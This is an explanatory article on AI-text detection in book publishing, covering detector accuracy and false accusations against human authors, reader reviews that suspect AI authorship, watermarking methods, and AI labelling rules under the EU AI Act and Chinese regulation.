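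The model's larger vocabulary was the main sign that a machine had written the text. Where Christie or Sayers wrote "said", the model tended to use "remarked" or "responded". Suvanto and colleagues measured this variety as entropy, or how unpredictable each word is, and found 9.164 bits for the machine's text and 8.875 for the human text. Each extra bit doubles the effective number of words in use, so the difference of 0.289 bits means about 22 percent more variety (2^0.289 ≈ 1.22).

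These results are relevant to edited text because every machine excerpt was a rewriting of a human one. The plot, characters and details were Christie's or Sayers's, but the programs still detected the model's wording. They would probably also flag the chapters of a novelist who wrote them herself and had a model polish them. The model would have chosen many of the words, but it would be wrong to conclude that it had written her book.

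Editing in the other direction, in which a person or a program reworks a model's draft to disguise it, is harder to catch. When Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues ran AI text through a paraphrasing program in 2023, one detector's success rate fell from 70.3 to 4.6 percent, with the rate of false alarms held at 1 percent. Detectors have improved greatly since then, but so have the tools for getting past them. A single accuracy figure is therefore not much use to a publisher who doesn't know how the AI text was made.

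### False alarms among honest authors

The Authors Guild tested five detectors on ten of its own articles, all from 2022 or earlier, and published the results in *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026). Pangram rated all ten as 0 percent AI. Originality.ai rated none above 1 percent, and Grammarly none above 9 percent. ZeroGPT rated four as more than half AI, including an obituary of Joan Didion. Sidekicker.ai rated every article at least 71 percent AI.

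The test is good evidence against the two worst tools but only weak evidence for the best, because a program that called every text human would also have scored perfectly. Ten articles are far too few to measure a low error rate. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of all human texts would still get all ten right about one time in eighteen. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 human texts with no false alarms.

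Even a low error rate produces false accusations when enough authors take the test. If humans wrote all 5,000 books that carried the Guild's label in March 2026, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of human books would flag 50 of them. At the rate Pangram's maker reports for test texts, 4 in 10,000, it would flag two. These figures assume one verdict per book. Suvanto's best program misclassified almost 2 percent of its 100-word excerpts, and an 80,000-word novel contains 800 passages of that length. At that rate, about 15 would be misclassified, and a hostile reader could quote those and ignore the rest.

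The chance that a flagged author is innocent also depends on how common AI text is. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of AI manuscripts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones, and a publisher tests 10,000 manuscripts. If 2,000 are AI-generated, the detector flags 1,800 correctly and 80 by mistake, so only about 4 percent of flagged authors are innocent. If 100 are AI-generated, it flags 90 correctly and 99 by mistake, so more than half are innocent. So a flag is stronger evidence against an anonymous self-published romance than against a manuscript from one of a publisher's regular authors.

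Detectors also misjudge some writers more often than others. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of English exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, probably because the essays used a narrower range of words. The Guild also worries about experienced writers whose polished prose resembles the text the models learned from. It says some authors have begun changing how they write so as not to sound like AI.

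Public accusers can also choose their detector. Somebody who dislikes a prize-winning story can try one program after another until one flags it as AI, and Sidekicker.ai would probably do so at once. In the controversy over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, readers reported that Pangram, a better detector, had rated Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove" as 100 percent AI. The magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, and the Commonwealth Foundation stood by it, though the foundation said it would review its selection process. In Falade's case, a journalist's report from detection software listed 46 em dashes and 18 sentences built on "not X, but Y". In an 80,000-word novel, that would be one dash every 1,700 words, which is not unusual.

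The Guild advises publishers never to cancel a book because of a detector's result alone and to give the author a full chance to respond. Its *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026) reports that publishers have already cancelled several books for supposedly containing AI-generated text.

### "AI-generated" as a complaint about quality

Readers accuse books of being AI-written without using any detection software. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) studied 863 one- to three-star reviews, collected in early 2026, of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. He used a language model to score how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. A second model agreed almost perfectly with these scores on a sample of the reviews.

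Only 38 of the reviews (4.4 percent) clearly raised the suspicion. It was far more common in reviews of books about generative AI (13 of 37) than in reviews of other books, such as those on gardening (8 of 141) or programming languages (1 of 104). Readers who have just read several chapters about chatbots may think of them more readily when a passage is dull. But the generative AI category also had the most self-published titles, so some of the suspicion was probably justified.

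Dibia found two kinds of accusation. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as shorthand for generic or shallow writing, with little sign that they meant it literally. Others pointed to evidence, reporting for example that a book was full of ChatGPT's replies or that its author did not exist. Sometimes several reviewers of the same book did so independently. Reviewers who suspected AI also complained much more about shallow content and poor presentation than other critical reviewers did.

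If "AI-generated" has come to mean "bad", some buyers will take a "human-authored" label to mean "good", although the label does not guarantee quality.

Reviews warn some buyers about suspected AI writing, but the star rating may not show it. Half of the critical reviews of the book that drew the most suspicion mentioned AI, yet it had 4.1 stars. Dibia's sample leans towards the reviews that other shoppers voted most helpful and covers only bestsellers, so suspicion may be more or less common among the hundreds of thousands of books that few people read.

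### What the law requires

Authors' organisations would prefer the law to make AI companies and their customers do the labelling. The Guild has lobbied for this since 2023 and agrees that AI-generated books should carry the label instead of human ones. The United States has no general law requiring AI labels on books, and California's AI transparency law covers pictures, video and sound but not text.

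The European Union's AI Act goes further, with labelling duties in Article 50 that began to apply on 2 August 2026, though lawmakers agreed to give systems already on the market a few extra months to add hidden marks. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output, including text, in a form that a machine can detect, unless the system only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user put in. People and organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

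The disclosure duty will seldom help someone choosing a novel. Most fiction is not meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, and a publisher who edits a book and takes responsibility for it would be exempt anyway. The exemption makes sense for news, where readers mainly need somebody to answer for the facts, but it works much less well for readers who want to know whether a person chose the words.

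The hidden mark could matter more. One method, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, uses a secret key to split the possible next words in half at each step and nudges the model towards one half. Someone with the key can count how many words come from the favoured half. In 200 words of human prose the count should be about 100. Fewer than one in ten million such passages would reach 140 by chance.

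If the user rewrites enough of the passage to bring the count down to 120, the result is less conclusive. Human writing would reach a count that high by chance about three times in a thousand, so flagging it would produce about 15 false alarms in 5,000 honest books. The method also detects only text from models whose makers applied the watermark. A determined producer can use a downloadable model without one, or rewrite the story in her own words.

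China's rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, also cover ordinary users. AI services must attach a visible label to generated text and put a hidden one in the file's metadata. They may leave off the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling the text, but must then keep a record for at least six months. People who post AI-generated content online must declare it and may not remove or forge the labels.

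Chinese online platforms must also check what their users post. If a file has no hidden label and the user has declared nothing, but the platform detects traces of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI. An author who publishes a serial novel online could therefore find that warning beside a chapter she wrote herself. The same kind of detection software classified a human-written obituary of Joan Didion as mostly AI.
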